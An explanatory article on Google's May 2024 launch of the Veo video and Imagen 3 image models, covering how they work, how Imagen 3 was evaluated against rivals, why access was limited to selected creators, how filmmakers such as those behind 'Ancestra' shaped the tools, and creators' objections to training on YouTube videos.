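# Eli Collins and Google's limited release of Veo and Imagen 3 in May 2024

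## What Collins announced at Google I/O 2024

On 14 May 2024, at its annual developer conference, I/O, Google announced two generative AI models. Veo makes video from a written description or an image, and Imagen 3 makes still images from text. Google announced them in a blog post, *New generative media models and tools, built with and for creators*. VentureBeat attributed the post to Eli Collins, a vice president for product management, and Douglas Eck, a senior research director. Collins worked at Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division. Google released both models first to selected creators, with a waitlist for others.

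Three months earlier, OpenAI had shown its own video model, Sora. OpenAI's *Sora* web page promised videos up to a minute long, but offered access only to testers looking for harms and to some artists, designers and filmmakers. A spokesperson said the company had no plan to make Sora broadly available any time soon, according to Axios' *OpenAI joins race to make videos from text prompts* (2024). In May, Sora was still the leading video model, though few people could use it. Collins and Eck do not mention Sora in their post, but reporters immediately compared it with Veo. VentureBeat wrote that nothing had come close to Sora's realism until Veo. Engadget's *Google unveils Veo and Imagen 3, its latest AI media creation models* was less enthusiastic, saying that neither model sounded "particularly revolutionary" and that both looked like a way to keep up with Sora and with DALL-E 3, OpenAI's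 image generator.

### The claims

The two most concrete claims about Veo were that it would produce high-definition video at 1080p (1,920 by 1,080 pixels) and that clips "can go beyond a minute". The second claim seems to be a response to Sora's one-minute limit, though Tom's Guide's *Google Veo unveiled* pointed out that Google did not say how far beyond a minute.

Collins and Eck also wrote that Veo captures the tone of a prompt, renders the details of long ones, and understands film terms such as "timelapse" or "aerial shots of a landscape". Engadget thought that knowing what a timelapse is should be "table stakes" for a video model. Collins and Eck described Veo's footage as consistent, with people, animals and objects moving realistically through a shot. Google's product page, which VentureBeat quoted at length, said Veo could also edit video. Given an aerial shot of a coastline and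 an instruction to add kayaks, it would return a new version with kayaks in it.

In the post, Collins and Eck called Imagen 3 Google's "highest quality text-to-image model". They promised more detail, lifelike images, better handling of small details in long prompts, and far fewer "distracting visual artifacts", such as garbled textures or misshapen objects. They also called it Google's best model yet for rendering text, a known weakness of image generators. One sample image showed a library entrance with "Central Library" carved into the stone. They compared Imagen 3 only with Google's own earlier models, not with competitors such as DALL-E 3.

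### From a prompt to a clip

Both models use a method called latent diffusion. In the May post, Google said little about how Veo works beyond listing seven earlier Google systems it built on, including Imagen-Video, Phenaki and Lumiere. On the product page, Google also credited "latent diffusion transformers" with keeping characters and objects in place from frame to frame. Google later published a technical report, *Veo*, but it describes the second version, Veo 2. The description below therefore covers the general method and includes details of the first Veo only where a source gives them.

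A minute of 1080p video at 24 frames a second contains about three billion pixels, each with three colour values. Training a network directly on that much data would take a lot of computing power, so engineers first train an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. One compresses a video into a much smaller block of numbers, called the "latent" representation, and the other rebuilds the video from it. The block has a time dimension as well as height and width, so one block represents a whole clip.

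Next comes the diffusion part. Engineers take the latent block of a real video, add random noise to it, and train a second network to remove the noise. In the standard formulation, a training example looks like this:

z_t = √(a_t) · z + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here z is the clean block, ε is random noise, and a_t sets the mixture at noise level t. The block is almost clean when a_t is near 1 and almost pure noise when it is near 0. The network receives z_t, the noise level and a caption of the video, and learns to identify the noise. The captions let it connect words to pictures. Google "added more details to the captions" in Veo's training data, according to the product page VentureBeat quotes, presumably because a model can hardly learn what "timelapse" means from captions that never use the word.

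Now suppose a user types "aerial shot of a rocky coastline at sunset".

1. A text encoder turns the words into numbers. In the first Veo this was an encoder called UL2, according to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for machine-learning developers. If the user also supplies an image, another encoder extracts its visual information, and the system merges the two into a single embedded prompt.
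2. The system fills a latent block with pure random noise. There is no coastline in it yet.
3. The denoising network, a transformer (the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots), takes in the noisy block and the encoded prompt and removes a little of the noise. It repeats this many times. Because the prompt steers every pass, what emerges from the noise is a block that fits the words.
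4. The decoder half of the autoencoder expands the finished block into frames of pixels, and the user has a clip.

Sora works in much the same way. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Sora's encoder also compresses video along the time dimension and that a transformer cleans up the noisy result. A system that drew one frame after another could easily lose track of a face that went out of view. Axios noted that Sora generates the entire video at once, which helps keep a subject the same when it reappears. That is a decent reason to expect more consistent footage from this kind of model, but it doesn't show how consistent Veo's footage was.

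Imagen 3 generates still images. They are 1,024 by 1,024 pixels by default, and a further step can enlarge them by a factor of two, four or eight.

### How Imagen 3 did against its rivals

In August 2024, Google's Imagen 3 Team published *Imagen 3*, a paper comparing the model with its predecessor, Imagen 2, and four outside systems: DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6, Stable Diffusion 3 Large and the older Stable Diffusion XL. The study relied mainly on side-by-side comparisons, in which a rater saw images from two unnamed models, in random left-right order, and picked one. Each pairing of models on a given question and set of prompts received 2,500 ratings. The team converted the wins and losses into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. In all, the team collected 366,569 ratings from 3,225 people of 71 nationalities.

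Four of the five tests used this design. For the fifth, raters simply counted the objects in an image.

| What raters judged | Prompts | Result for Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 1,970 prompts in three sets | First, by a wide margin on one set and a slight one on another |
| Match between prompt and image | The same three sets | First on two sets, roughly level with two rivals on the third |
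| Visual appeal, without seeing the prompt | The same three sets | Second to Midjourney v6 |
| Match to a long, detailed description | 1,000 captions, 136 words on average | First, with a 63% win rate against the runner-up |
| Correct number of objects | Requests for one to ten objects | First, with 58.6% accuracy |

The fourth row gives the strongest support for any claim in the May post. Collins and Eck had said that Imagen 3 picks up small details from long prompts, and this test addressed that claim directly. The team found that raters struggled to check an image against more than a hundred words of text, so it used captions that people had written for real photographs and asked raters which generated image was closer in content to the original photograph. Imagen 3 won by 114 Elo points.

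Imagen 3 ranked first in overall preference, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the prompts. It led clearly on GenAI-Bench, a set of 1,600 prompts from professional designers, while the four leading models finished close together on the 170 prompts of DALL-E 3 Eval. When raters judged only visual appeal, without seeing the prompt, Midjourney v6 won narrowly on GenAI-Bench and clearly on DALL-E 3 Eval. Imagen 3's advantage seems to have come largely from following the prompt, and less from making more attractive pictures.

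Every model in the study struggled with counting. Imagen 3 beat DALL-E 3, the runner-up, by 12 percentage points but still got the number wrong in about two of every five images. Accuracy fell by 51.6 points between prompts asking for one object and those asking for five. The Imagen 3 Team also listed prompts about relative scale, actions ("a person throws a football") and combinations such as "one red hat and a black glass book" among the hardest for all models.

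Some of the claims made in May were never tested directly. None of the five human evaluations covers text rendering, which Collins and Eck had singled out, and none isolates visual errors. The team told raters to ignore defects when judging how well an image matched its prompt. The broader claim that Imagen 3 improved on Google's earlier work is well supported, because Imagen 2 was in the comparison and trailed the leading models by a large gap.

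Google designed the test of its own model carefully. An outside platform selected the raters at random, no rater took part in more than a tenth of the studies, and the team reported a loss to Midjourney. However, Google chose the rivals and the questions, and it tested its highest-quality configuration while warning that products using Imagen 3 might perform differently. The automatic measurements in the same report are also less clear-cut than the human ratings. Three standard metrics compare the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 model that human raters placed well behind Imagen 3, beat it on two of them. The team attributes one of those two results to having deliberately steered Imagen 3 toward more vivid, stylised colours. That is plausible, and the human ratings are probably the better guide to what users want, but the results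 show that "highest quality" depends heavily on how quality is measured.

Google released an upgraded Imagen 3 that December and repeated part of the test on GenAI-Bench, adding five newer competing models. The upgrade ranked first in preference, visual quality and match to the prompt. This result provides no further evidence about the version that Collins and Eck announced in May.

### What there was to go on for Veo

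At launch, the evidence for Veo consisted of clips. TechRadar reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, showed one of a car speeding through a dystopian cyberpunk city. Engadget described a very short promotional film with the actor and filmmaker Donald Glover, in which a convertible arrives at a European house and a sailboat glides across the sea. Google also posted clips online with their prompts. VentureBeat found the results "nearly indistinguishable from live action or skilled computer generated animations".

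Collins and Eck stated that Veo had generated all the videos in the post and that nobody had modified them. The post included the prompts, so viewers could check whether each clip matched its prompt. But Google chose the clips, and the post doesn't indicate how many attempts each one took. The clips show what Veo can produce, but they can't show how consistent it is, because a showreel leaves out the failures.

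Google's later publications did not supply the missing measurements. *Veo and Imagen 3* (Barkley, 2024), published when the company first offered Veo to business customers in December 2024, repeated the May language about consistent and coherent footage almost word for word and illustrated it with short clips, but gave no measurements. Thirteen days later, *State-of-the-art video and image generation with Veo 2 and Imagen 3* (van den Oord and Roman, 2024) reported head-to-head comparisons by human raters, but these were for Veo 2. It mentioned the first Veo only in passing, describing Veo 2 as "much better than previous Veo models" without giving a number.

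According to the same remark, Veo 2 was still poor at producing consistent text and prone to small errors that "mark videos as clearly fake". Since Veo 2 was much better than the first Veo, the first very likely had these faults too, and probably worse. This is the closest thing to a check on the launch clips, and it suggests that Veo was less impressive than they made it look.

The May post's claim that Veo could make videos "beyond a minute" is harder to settle. In September 2024, Collins (2024) announced in *Empowering YouTube creators with generative AI* that Veo would come to YouTube Shorts, the site's short-video format, where it would make six-second clips. Even Veo 2, which van den Oord and Roman described as able to reach minutes in length, launched with an eight-second limit, according to Fortune (2024). Users of these products could not make videos longer than a minute, but that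 doesn't contradict the May post. A model may be able to make a minute of video while a product stops at six seconds, since longer clips take more computing power and leave more room for errors. Collins told Wired that month that much of the work lay in building something "useful to people, scalable, and deployable" (reprinted in TechInformed, 2024).

These results are from 2024, and later models have replaced both Veo and Imagen 3. OpenAI did not release Sora until that December, a week before Veo 2 appeared. In May 2025, Collins introduced Veo 3, which added sound, and Imagen 4, which was better at spelling, in *Fuel your creativity with new generative media models and tools* (2025). A year later Google presented Gemini Omni, which makes ten-second videos and replaces Veo in the Gemini app, according to Google's *Gemini Omni* page. Google did not disclose which benchmarks it had used to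 compare Omni with Veo 3, so outsiders again had little to check, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model*. Google has also deprecated every Imagen model in favour of the image models in its Gemini family, with a shutdown date as early as 17 August 2026, according to its developer guide *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*.

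OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the end date for developers' access, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) linked the decision to Sora's heavy use of computing power during a shortage.

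## Who was given access, and the reasons for the limits

In Google's announcement post of 14 May 2024, Collins and Eck called the people with early access "select creators" and described the arrangement as a private preview, meaning only people Google admits can use the product.

Veo and Imagen 3 had different access rules, which Iljic and Yim (2024) set out the same day in *Introducing VideoFX, plus new features for ImageFX and MusicFX*. Both were product managers at Google Labs, the part of the company that runs public experiments.

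Google offered Veo through VideoFX, a new web tool that turned a text prompt into a clip and had a storyboard mode for building a film scene by scene. VideoFX was in private preview, starting in the US, so only people Google admitted could use it. PetaPixel's *Google’s Veo Video Generator and Imagen 3 Try to Keep Up* (2024) reported that selected creators would get access over the following weeks.

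ImageFX had been running since February, and Google was now offering it in 110 countries and 37 languages. Users could make images and try a new brush for editing parts of a picture. But Imagen 3 had its own waitlist, and users without an invitation got an older model.

A day later, McHugh-Johnson (2024) used a third label in *100 things we announced at I/O 2024*, writing that Google had rolled out Imagen 3 to "Trusted Testers", the company's name for selected outside users who try a product before general release. The phrase suggests security vetting more than "select creators" does, but Collins and Eck never used it, and McHugh-Johnson applied it only to Imagen 3. Collins, Eck and McHugh-Johnson did not explain how Google chose people from the waitlists.

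### The reasons Google gave

Collins and Eck gave two reasons for working with creators. First, Google wanted to learn from filmmakers how Veo could best help storytellers, and wanted creators to "have a voice" in how it developed its technology. Second, feedback from creators and other outsiders helped Google release its models safely, alongside safety tests, filters and watermarks. They don't mention deepfakes or present the waitlist as a safeguard. The waitlist may well have been one, since releasing a model responsibly often means releasing it slowly, but that is an inference.

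Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, came closer to naming the danger. In *Building on our commitment to delivering responsible AI* (2024), published on the day of the launch, they wrote that as the models' outputs became more realistic, Google also had to consider how people could misuse them. They were introducing the extension of SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, to text and video. Their point supports labelling AI-generated videos, but they didn't apply it to who should be able to make them.

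A year earlier, Manyika had linked the risk of misuse to limits on access for a different product, Universal Translator. This experimental dubbing service translated a speaker's voice and matched the lip movements to the new language. In a radio interview on 12 May 2023, Marketplace's *Google's "bold and responsible" approach to AI* (2023), Manyika said that the same technology "can be misused to create deepfakes", and that Google made sure only authorised partners could use it. Manyika had made the same argument two days earlier in *Being bold on AI means being responsible from the start* (2023), referring to "bad actors" instead of deepfakes.

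So Google was willing to give this reason publicly when it thought it applied. Collins does not seem to have made any statement at the time of the launch giving it for Veo or Imagen 3. I don't infer much from this, because the products were different.

Universal Translator made real people appear to speak a language they hadn't spoken, so Google could hardly discuss it without bringing up deepfakes. VideoFX, as Iljic and Yim described it, started from a text prompt, and Veo did not yet generate speech. Collins may have had deepfakes in mind and preferred not to mention them at a launch, but it was Manyika who explicitly linked them to restricted access.

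Google's clearest statement about slow release came seven months later, with Veo 2. Van den Oord and Roman wrote that the company had been "intentionally measured" in making Veo more widely available, so that it could find and fix problems with quality and safety. *Google DeepMind’s new Veo 2 AI video generator trounces OpenAI’s Sora* (Meyer, 2024) reported that the company denied the EU's AI Act was the reason ImageFX was unavailable in Germany, where Meyer was writing. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said on the day of the Veo 2 announcement that Google often starts experiments in one market or a few and expands later.

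### The argument for letting a few people in first

Van den Oord and Roman's remark condenses a common argument for staged release, which has three premises:

1. A small group can do less harm with a model than the general public can.
2. The group's use of the model reveals its problems.
3. The company fixes those problems before it lets more people in.

If all three hold, the public eventually gets a safer model, and little goes wrong in the meantime.

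Limiting access probably reduces misuse, because fewer people can attempt it and the company can remove testers who break the rules. But a single tester could still post a convincing fake for millions of people to see, since a preview doesn't limit who can watch the videos.

The second premise is more doubtful. Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report*, on a later version of the model, divides the risks from its content into deliberate misuse, such as disinformation or fraud, and failures that occur in ordinary use. Filmmakers are well placed to find the ordinary failures, some of which matter for deepfakes. If a director asks for "a president giving a speech" and gets a recognisable living politician, Google learns about a serious problem from someone who wasn't trying to deceive anybody. But a director with a reputation to protect is unlikely to spend an afternoon rewording a forbidden request until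 it gets past the filters, as a fraudster might.

The risk of misuse depends on the size of the group. If one user in 10,000 (an invented figure) would try to make a deceptive video of a real person, a random group of 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of including at least one such user (1 − 0.9999^1000), and a million users would include about 100. Google presumably lowered the chance further by choosing established creators. This puts the first two premises in tension, because a preview with hardly any would-be deceivers is safe but reveals little about what deceivers would do.

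The waitlist also brought in other kinds of people, such as Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, who got access to Veo 2. In *Veo 2*, Willison (2024) described asking for a pelican riding a bicycle along a coastal path, the same prompt Willison had given Sora a week earlier. The prompt is a good test of what a model can draw, but it doesn't test how someone might abuse the model.

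In Google's *A developer's guide to getting started with Imagen 3 on Vertex AI*, Nguyen (2024) grouped feedback from early users into three themes. Two were about image quality, speed and following the prompt. The third was about safety, specifically customers' wish for watermarks and filters. Nguyen didn't list any ways testers had got around these safeguards.

Google also used red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output. Supporters of staged release can reasonably argue that a small preview allows time for this work, with specialists looking for deliberate misuse while filmmakers mostly help make the product useful. This argument is easier to defend, and it fits what Collins and Eck wrote about the filmmakers.

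The third premise requires someone with the power to delay a release. Google DeepMind had such a body by the time of Veo 2. Its *Veo 2 Model Card* states that the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed safety assessment results to make release decisions. It is harder to establish whether problems found in the preview led to fixes. Van den Oord and Roman named no safety problem that testers had found and Google had then fixed, and neither did Collins when announcing Veo 3. Google might have had good reason to keep such details private, since describing a weakness can help people exploit it, but without them outsiders have little way of checking the premise.

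### How access widened

Google opened Imagen 3 first, making it available to ImageFX users across the US in mid-August 2024 (Mishra, 2024, *Google releases text-to-image AI generator tool 'Imagen 3' in US*). Android Central's *Google's Imagen 3 is now open to everyone in the US* noted that the company had skipped its usual big announcement. Neither article reported a safety reason for the timing.

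Both outlets reported stricter content limits. Android Central thought these were probably a response to problems with an earlier Gemini model. If so, the private preview wasn't the main reason Google adopted them.

In December 2024 Google extended access to businesses through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for building AI applications. HotHardware's *Google's Veo AI Model Turns Images And Text Into High-Quality HD Videos* reported that Veo was in private preview there and that Imagen 3 had become available to Google Cloud customers.

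On 16 December, Google added Veo 2 to VideoFX and admitted more users, but kept the waitlist and the restriction to the US. The upgraded Imagen 3 went to ImageFX users in more than 100 countries. Veo's gradual release is the only part of the original rollout for which Google clearly gave a safety reason, in van den Oord and Roman's remark about measured growth.

In a TechCrunch interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Google DeepMind Unveils a New Video Model To Rival Sora*, Collins said Veo 2 would come to Vertex AI "as the model becomes ready for use at scale". Collins added that Google would keep improving the model in response to users' feedback and look for places to use it in other products. "Ready" could include "safe", but Collins didn't mention safety in these remarks and probably meant that the model had to work reliably for many customers at once. Google later opened Veo 2 to developers,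 who could build eight-second clips into their own applications, according to Google's *Bring your ideas to life*.

Google had dropped the waitlist by the time Collins announced its newest video model, Veo 3, in May 2025. That day, US subscribers to Google's Ultra plan could use the model in the Gemini app and in Flow, a new filmmaking tool, and business customers could use it on Vertex AI. Collins gave no safety reason for the main limits, which were now a subscription and a US location, but wrote that partnerships with filmmakers and other artists had helped Google shape its products responsibly and that Veo 3's videos would carry SynthID watermarks.

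Veo 3 reached paying customers immediately, even though it could generate dialogue, which made it a better tool for impersonating someone. This is some evidence that fear of deepfakes was not the main reason for limiting the first Veo. But Google had by then had another year to work on its safeguards, and a supporter of staged release would expect later versions to need less time in preview.

In 2026 Google began to restrict particular features more than particular users. In May it launched its new video model, Gemini Omni Flash, to all paying Gemini subscribers worldwide, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*, and made it free in YouTube Shorts. But it held back the ability to edit speech and other audio in videos. The Next Web quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, as writing that the company was still working out how to offer this "responsibly".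 He thus gave an explicit safety reason for delaying one feature, but not the whole model.

Google also let users create avatars with their own face and voice, but only after they recorded themselves speaking a series of numbers. eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts* described this check as a response to concerns about deepfakes. Limits like these seem to address impersonation better than a waitlist for filmmakers does, because they apply to everyone and restrict the abilities an impersonator would want.

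The most recent release, Omni 1.2 Flash, arrived on 5 November 2026 and makes clips of up to 15 seconds. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* that only Ultra subscribers could use it in the Gemini app at first, while developers and businesses had separate access. People without a subscription could try it in Flow and in Google Vids, a video editor, perhaps without every feature. Oberoi reported no safety reason for these differences, which look like ordinary pricing tiers.

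### Competition, quality and cost

PetaPixel and Engadget both presented the May 2024 launch as an attempt to keep up with OpenAI. VentureBeat's *Google takes on OpenAI's Sora* observed that Google was following OpenAI's example by showing a video model without releasing it to the public. Competition is a plausible reason for the timing of the Veo announcement, but it explains the limited access only indirectly, because a company that hurries to announce a model may not have a finished product to release.

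There is good evidence that Veo was unfinished. Digital Trends' *Google strikes back with an answer to OpenAI’s Sora launch* (2024) quotes Collins telling TechCrunch that even with Veo 2, "coherence and consistency are areas for growth". Collins said the model could follow a prompt for a couple of minutes, but struggled with complex prompts over long stretches, with keeping characters consistent and with fast or complicated motion. The first Veo was weaker, so Google had even more reason to test it with volunteers before selling it.

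The amount of computing Veo needed probably mattered too. Kilpatrick's *How a Moonshot Led to Google DeepMind's Veo 3* describes the first Veo as not yet optimised for broad use, and Veo 2 as efficient enough for many more people. The article is a weak source, since it appears to be a machine-made write-up of an interview with Dumitru Erhan, who co-led Veo's development. But the limits on Veo 2 also support this explanation. Google said the model could produce two minutes of video at 4K resolution, while VideoFX gave users eight seconds at 720p. At the same frame rate, that is about 144 times fewer pixels. Limiting length and resolution this way saves a great deal of computing, but an eight-second clip is still long enough to be a damaging fake.

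Cost would also help explain why the two models opened at such different speeds. Both began in private preview on the same day, but Imagen 3 was open to the US public after three months, while the first Veo never had a comparable general release in VideoFX before Veo 2 replaced it there. People can use still images to deceive too, but concern about misuse could explain part of that gap if Google considered fake video more dangerous. Video was also much more expensive to generate and further from finished, and those two problems would have justified a waitlist on their own.

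## How filmmakers took part in Veo's development

In Google's May 2024 announcement, Collins and Eck claimed that working with filmmakers helps the company "improve the way we design, build and deploy our technologies". Good evidence for this would be a filmmaker who needed something Veo couldn't do, a change Google made as a result, and some sign that other users got the change too. Praise from an artist isn't enough, since people can enjoy a tool they didn't help shape.

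### Donald Glover's film

In 2024 Google showcased its work with Donald Glover, who tried out Veo for a short film with his creative studio, Gilga. At I/O, Hassabis played a polished video shot at Glover's farm in Ojai, California. Quartz described Glover and his team sitting around a table with Google staff, watching Veo generate a clip of a 1960s convertible driving up to a Mediterranean palace, and quoted Glover as saying, "It looks good."

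Glover liked Veo's speed most. "You can make a mistake faster", he said, adding that this was all an artist really wants. According to TechRadar's *Google reveals new video-generation AI tool, Veo* (2024), Kory Mathewson, a Google DeepMind research scientist who worked with him, thought that Veo let filmmakers visualise ideas ten or a hundred times faster than before. That figure was his impression rather than a measurement. With Veo, a director could look at several rough versions of the car's arrival before anyone hired a car.

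Glover also said that "everyone's gonna become a director", in a clip quoted in Digital Trends' *Donald Glover is making a movie with Google’s new video AI* (2024). Hardly anyone could use Veo at the time. Google didn't show the film at I/O but promised it was "coming soon". As of December 2026, there appears to be no report of its release. Collins and Eck named nothing in Veo that Google had changed because of Glover, so the project is evidence only of what one filmmaker thought the tool was good for.

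They also named three musicians, Wyclef Jean, Justin Tranter and Marc Rebillet, who had recorded demos with Google's experimental Music AI Sandbox.

### What DeepMind built for "Ancestra"

Better evidence came in May 2025, when Google announced at I/O a partnership with Primordial Soup, a company founded by the director Darren Aronofsky. The Washington Times (2025) reported that three filmmakers would get early access to Veo. Each would make a short film with Aronofsky as mentor. The first film, Eliza McNitt's "Ancestra", is eight minutes long and follows a mother whose baby is born with a hole in its heart. It draws on McNitt's own birth and premiered at the Tribeca Festival on 13 June 2025.

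Mathewson (2025) reported in *Behind “ANCESTRA”* that more than 200 people worked on the film. McNitt shot the dramatic scenes with actors and used Veo for things that are hard or impossible to film, including a baby in the womb, a journey through the human body, and the view from inside a hatching crocodile egg.

The team gave Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, photographs that McNitt's father had taken on the day she was born, and asked it to describe them precisely. They used the descriptions as prompts for Imagen, which produced still pictures that Veo then animated. But McNitt also wanted the generated footage to match her live-action scenes, and she wanted control over the camera, which written prompts didn't give her.

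To keep the unborn baby consistent from shot to shot, the team fine-tuned an Imagen model, training it further on a small set of reference images. For the journey through the body, they built a virtual 3D body, moved a virtual camera through it and recorded a rough version of the shot, because a camera's exact path is much easier to show than to describe in words. Veo then generated new footage that followed the same movement, a technique called motion matching.

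For the birth scene, Veo took the live-action footage, a description of the scene and a marked area for the baby, and it generated a newborn there while keeping the rest of the shot the same. Visual effects artists then refined the result.

On 20 May 2025, a few weeks before the premiere, Collins announced new features for Veo 2 that were "informed by our work with creators and filmmakers", some of which closely resemble what McNitt needed.

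| Problem in "Ancestra" | DeepMind's solution | Closest function Collins announced |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the unborn baby consistent | Fine-tuned Imagen model | Reference images of characters, objects and styles, available at once in Flow |
| Following a planned camera path | Motion matching | Camera controls such as rotations and zooms, available at once in Flow |
| Putting a newborn into filmed footage | "Add object" | Adding and removing objects, promised for Vertex AI within weeks |

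Adding objects is the clearest match. DeepMind made it work for a director who needed it for her film, and Google announced it for customers under almost the same name. The other two matches are looser. A user who supplies reference images gets some of the consistency of fine-tuning without having to train a model. Camera controls let a user ask for a zoom, which is much less than copying the path of a draft shot, and motion matching was not on Collins's list. The customers were paying Flow subscribers in the US and, later, users of Google's cloud platform.

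It's also unclear how much of this Google would have built anyway. The kayak example from May 2024 shows that the idea of inserting objects didn't come from McNitt. Her film more likely led DeepMind to make it work on live-action footage to a professional standard. The demand for camera control was also well known. Moonvalley, a Toronto company, released a video model with camera and trajectory controls that July, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Behind DeepMind & Darren Aronofsky's AI-led short film slate* (2026). Still, "Ancestra" is decent evidence for at least the "build" part of the claim Collins and Eck had made a year earlier.

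There is less evidence of how filmmakers took part in developing Flow, which grew out of VideoFX. Hume, Carey and Iljic (2025) wrote in *Meet Flow* that Google had given filmmakers early access and "woven their insights into Flow". They named three of the filmmakers, Dave Clark, Henry Daubrez and Junie Lau, but didn't describe any of the insights.

### The films that followed

Primordial Soup's next project with DeepMind was less well received. "On This Day… 1776" is a year-long series of short videos about the American Revolution, with photorealistic AI versions of figures such as George Washington and Benjamin Franklin. Primordial Soup and Time magazine released the first episodes in January 2026. Ars Technica's *Why Darren Aronofsky thought an AI-generated historical docudrama was a good idea* (2026) reported that Ben Bitonti, the president of Time Studios, presented the series as an example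 of "artist-led use of AI". IT Brief New Zealand called the clips "visually off-kilter" and said the voices didn't quite fit the animation. In *Darren Aronofsky, Google DeepMind, and Salesforce proudly present an AI-merican Revolution*, The A.V. Club complained of "waxen characters" in the trailer.

"Love, Rendered", a documentary short from September 2026, is more interesting on the question of participation. Its director, Liz Garbus, is an Academy Award nominee, so she doesn't fit Google's promise to support "emerging" filmmakers. The film may not be one of the three planned shorts. It recreates the day that Burt and Ethelle Shatz, a couple married for over 70 years, first met. Nobody had photographed their meeting, and Burt's memory is failing.

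In *Recreating a 70-year love story frame by frame*, Chang (2026) wrote that engineers restored old photographs of the couple, then used performance capture to transfer their present-day mannerisms, such as the tilt of Burt's head, onto their younger likenesses. Ethelle sat with the team and corrected details like the curve of a staircase and the shape of a shoe heel. Her corrections changed the film, but Chang did not say that they changed the models. Chang pointed readers to photo restoration in the Gemini app but mentioned no public version of the performance capture.

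Google DeepMind also made its own animated short, "Dear Upstairs Neighbors", directed by the former Pixar artist Connie Qin He. The film's painterly style was so unusual that researchers had to develop new capabilities for it, according to Google's *How animators and AI researchers made ‘Dear Upstairs Neighbors’*. They built tools that let the artists fine-tune their own versions of Veo and Imagen on hand-made concept art. The artists also made rough animations in conventional 3D software and fed them to Veo to control how a scene unfolded.

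In *The future of Hollywood isn’t feeding prompts into vanilla gen AI models*, Pulliam-Moore (2026) admired the result but thought it would have looked far less impressive if made with the standard models. Pulliam-Moore expects AI companies to build more custom models for particular studios. If that happens, filmmakers with a partnership will get tools that fit their work, while others will get whatever parts of those tools Google releases as products.

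### Publicity, and who gets a say

Quartz described the 2024 collaborations as a defence against criticism, with Google "bringing artists in as spokespeople" before creative workers could object. Pulliam-Moore called "Dear Upstairs Neighbors" "very much a commercial for Google's technology". Both descriptions seem fair, but Google could also have learned from the partnerships it advertised. The publicity matters more for what outsiders hear, since the detailed accounts of how filmmakers influenced Veo come from Google's own staff. Neither Mathewson nor Hume and colleagues mention a request that Google turned down.

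Google also chose whom to consult. Hume and colleagues describe Clark as "focused on embracing new technology" and Lau as someone who views AI as "a vital collaborator". People like this are good at noticing what a tool lacks, and a company developing one should consult them. But they are unlikely to tell Google that it shouldn't build the tool, or that it should pay for the training material.

In an interview with Think with Google, Eck said filmmakers used to send a shot to effects artists and wait about a month for the result, but with AI they could have it in minutes. A famous actor and producer "just lit up" on hearing this. Effects artists were paid for that month of work, however, so their interests can differ from those of filmmakers. Many people in the industry fear that AI will take their jobs, and the main US unions for screen actors and writers want federal law to protect their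 members from it, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

Google and its partners can reply that these films employ people. "Ancestra" had a crew of more than 200, and Time Studios used union actors for the voices in the 1776 series, but we can't tell from this how many people a conventional production would have hired. Google also pays for AI education for independent filmmakers. *Building a community-led future for AI in film with Sundance Institute* presents this as a way to keep the future of film in storytellers' hands. The training lets more people take part, but it gives them little influence over how Google makes the tools.

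### YouTube videos as training data

Many more people may have contributed to Veo without being invited, through videos they posted on YouTube. In June 2025, CNBC's *Creators say they didn’t know Google uses YouTube to train AI* reported that Google was training Gemini and Veo 3 on YouTube videos. Google confirmed that it trained AI models on the site's videos, but said that it used only a subset and honoured its agreements with creators and media companies. It didn't say which videos or how many. CNBC calculated that just 1% of YouTube's catalogue of about 20 billion videos would come to 2.3 billion minutes. The article doesn't establish what Google used to train the first Veo.

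YouTube uploaders can't opt out of Google's own AI training. YouTube said it had disclosed the practice in a September 2024 blog post that mentioned "machine learning and AI applications", but none of the leading creators CNBC spoke to knew about it. A spokesperson said YouTube had always used its content to improve its products and that AI hadn't changed this.

Besides objecting that they weren't told, creators complain that they are "not getting anything in return", as Cory Williams, who makes the animated YouTube character Silly Crocodile, said in The Star's *Google is training AI tools on YouTube videos. Creators aren't happy* (2025). Others fear that Veo will help people imitate their channels. Vermillio, a company that sells protection for people's likenesses, compared a Veo 3 clip with a video by the YouTuber Brodie Moss and scored the match 71 out of 100 on its own scale, where anything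 above 10 counts as meaningful. The score shows a resemblance but can't prove that Google trained on that video, and Vermillio has a commercial interest in the result.

YouTube's spokesman Jack Malon pointed to the billions of dollars the site has paid creators and to its safeguards against misuse of AI. The payments are a share of advertising revenue, which creators were already earning before Veo existed. Some creators are not worried. Sam Beres, who has 10 million subscribers, told CNBC that Veo 3 was "friendly competition".

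Google's legal position rests partly on YouTube's terms of service, which give the company a broad, royalty-free licence to use whatever people upload. In June 2026, responding to musicians who had sued over its music model, Lyria 3, Google argued that the licence covers YouTube's affiliates, including Google, and allows them to "prepare derivative works", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists’ Lyria 3 AI training lawsuit*. Google also said the musicians had no evidence that it had trained on their songs. The case isn't about Veo, but the same argument would apply to videos.

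According to Southern (2026), in *Google Defends AI Training As Fair Use In Governance Paper*, Google also defended training on the public web that month as fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. The argument that the licence covers training relies on creators having already given permission, which Google would not have needed if training is fair use.

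Mark Lezama, a lawyer The Star interviewed, thought creators could argue that accepting the terms did not license AI training, but saw "room to argue on both sides". YouTubers have so far been more willing to sue other companies than Google. Tubefilter (2026) listed suits against Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance, Snap, Apple and Amazon, but none against Google. Possible reasons include the licence and YouTubers' dependence on the platform for income.

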